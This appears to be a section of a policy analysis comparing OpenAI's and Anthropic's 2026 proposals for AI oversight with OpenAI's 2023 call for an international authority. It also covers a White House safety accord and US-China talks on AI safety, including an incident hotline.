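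Critics questioned whether Anthropic should be designing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown tends to benefit the leader, and Amodei had written that pacing could buy time without "sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." But his plan would also put outside evaluators inside Anthropic and let the government block its models. The company would be giving up a lot of control to protect a lead it might have kept anyway.

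### The other companies and their employees

Google DeepMind took part in the G7 discussions, and in July Hassabis published his plan for a global watchdog led by the United States, though in his own name. Musk, who controls xAI, reacted favourably to Amodei's September plan, as did Altman, according to Karpf, but these reactions were not proposals. In May, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models, but that arrangement was only with the American government.

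The companies' broadest joint commitment of the year was also to Washington. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including outside audits, and says the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Accepting outside audits in any form was a change for Meta, which had opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU's code.

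Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms less kindly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no foreign members and is not legally binding. Even so, the American government, which had complained in February 2025 about "hand-wringing" over safety, was now asking developers for audits.

Employees again wanted to go further than most of their employers. In July, 1,134 people working at OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories signed a letter that Constantin lists among the earlier calls behind OpenAI's November proposal. Amodei signed a request that month for tools to slow AI development. This was easier for a chief executive to support than the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, because it left the decision to slow down for later.

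### Talks with China

In 2025, companies could say that an agreement with China was out of reach, and the claim was hard to disprove. It became harder to defend in September 2026, when American and Chinese officials were discussing how to coordinate on AI safety. OpenAI published its standards proposal during those discussions, three days before Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026) described the proposal as following from the talks. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) described Washington's outreach as tentative and mentioned a possible hotline. After the visit, Amodei praised the White House for steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

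Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. No written statement from the talks included this.

A hotline lets one government warn the other that an AI system has escaped or attacked something, but it does not let either government check what the other's companies are building. It could still be a foundation for further measures, since OpenAI's common severity levels would help both sides understand what a warning meant.

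However, OpenAI's September plan for global standards did not obviously include China. The institutes it wanted to build on are in countries such as Britain, Japan, India, France and Kenya, but not China. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asks whether Beijing would trust the United States to define the standards. It probably would not if CAISI were the main author, because the Commerce Department told CAISI in 2025 to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

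Amodei discussed China more explicitly but offered it little more reassurance. He wanted coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." The two aims can coexist. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear arms while restricting trade in technology. But the Soviet Union negotiated as a rough equal, whereas China would be agreeing to limit the pace of its AI development while behind the United States, which intended to keep it behind.

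### A real return or a US-led arrangement?

The table compares the companies' 2026 proposals with the powers that OpenAI's founders wanted in 2023 for an international authority. Anthropic's proposals in the table are mostly for national law.

| Power proposed in 2023 | OpenAI in 2026 | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect systems | IAEA named as a model; no inspector described | Embedded evaluators, which governments should require |
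| Require audits | Voluntary, under the White House accord | Yes, by American law |
| Test compliance with safety standards | Shared tests; each government decides whether to require them | Compulsory independent tests for four dangers |
| Restrict deployment | No licences or approvals; safeguards before each agreed threshold | Government may block or reverse a release |
| Set security requirements | Not among the three areas for standards | Yes, by American law |
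| Track computing power and energy use | Measures of automated research instead | Computing threshold for tests, and controls on chip exports |
| Limit the growth of capability | Limits agreed by laboratories, with no figure | Limits among democracies, and a legal wait of 60 to 90 days |

The case for a real return rests on OpenAI's reported actions as well as its statements. The company again wrote about losing control of AI and slowing the whole field, and it reports making sacrifices to pause its own work. Its concern grew as the technology advanced, as the founders' 2023 reasoning implied it should. It also stopped presenting competition mainly as a reason to regulate less.

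The other reading is that OpenAI kept its 2025 priorities and added safety to them. The United States would lead the July forum and the September standards. CAISI would have the central role, as in the partnership OpenAI designed in March 2025, and companies would still not need permission to release a model. The timing gives this reading some support, because OpenAI's detailed plans came after the government started to influence its releases.

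American leadership alone does not settle whether OpenAI returned to international oversight. The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, and Altman already wanted the United States to act first when he testified in 2023. The 2023 proposal counted as international oversight because an outside authority could examine an American company and tell it to hold back a product. By that standard, OpenAI returned to its earlier description of the danger but not to its earlier remedy. The second reading fits its detailed proposals better, particularly the September one, while the June and November posts leave room for the first.

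Anthropic had no earlier call for an international inspectorate to return to. It moved from supporting a scientific panel without powers to supporting national regulators that could stop a release, with a coalition of states coordinating their rules. If the United States and its allies adopted such laws, an international body would at least have national regulators to supervise. The same regulators could help enforce OpenAI's limits. If the laboratories agreed on a threshold, an official tester could enforce it with a secret passage of text and the legal right to run it on any frontier model.
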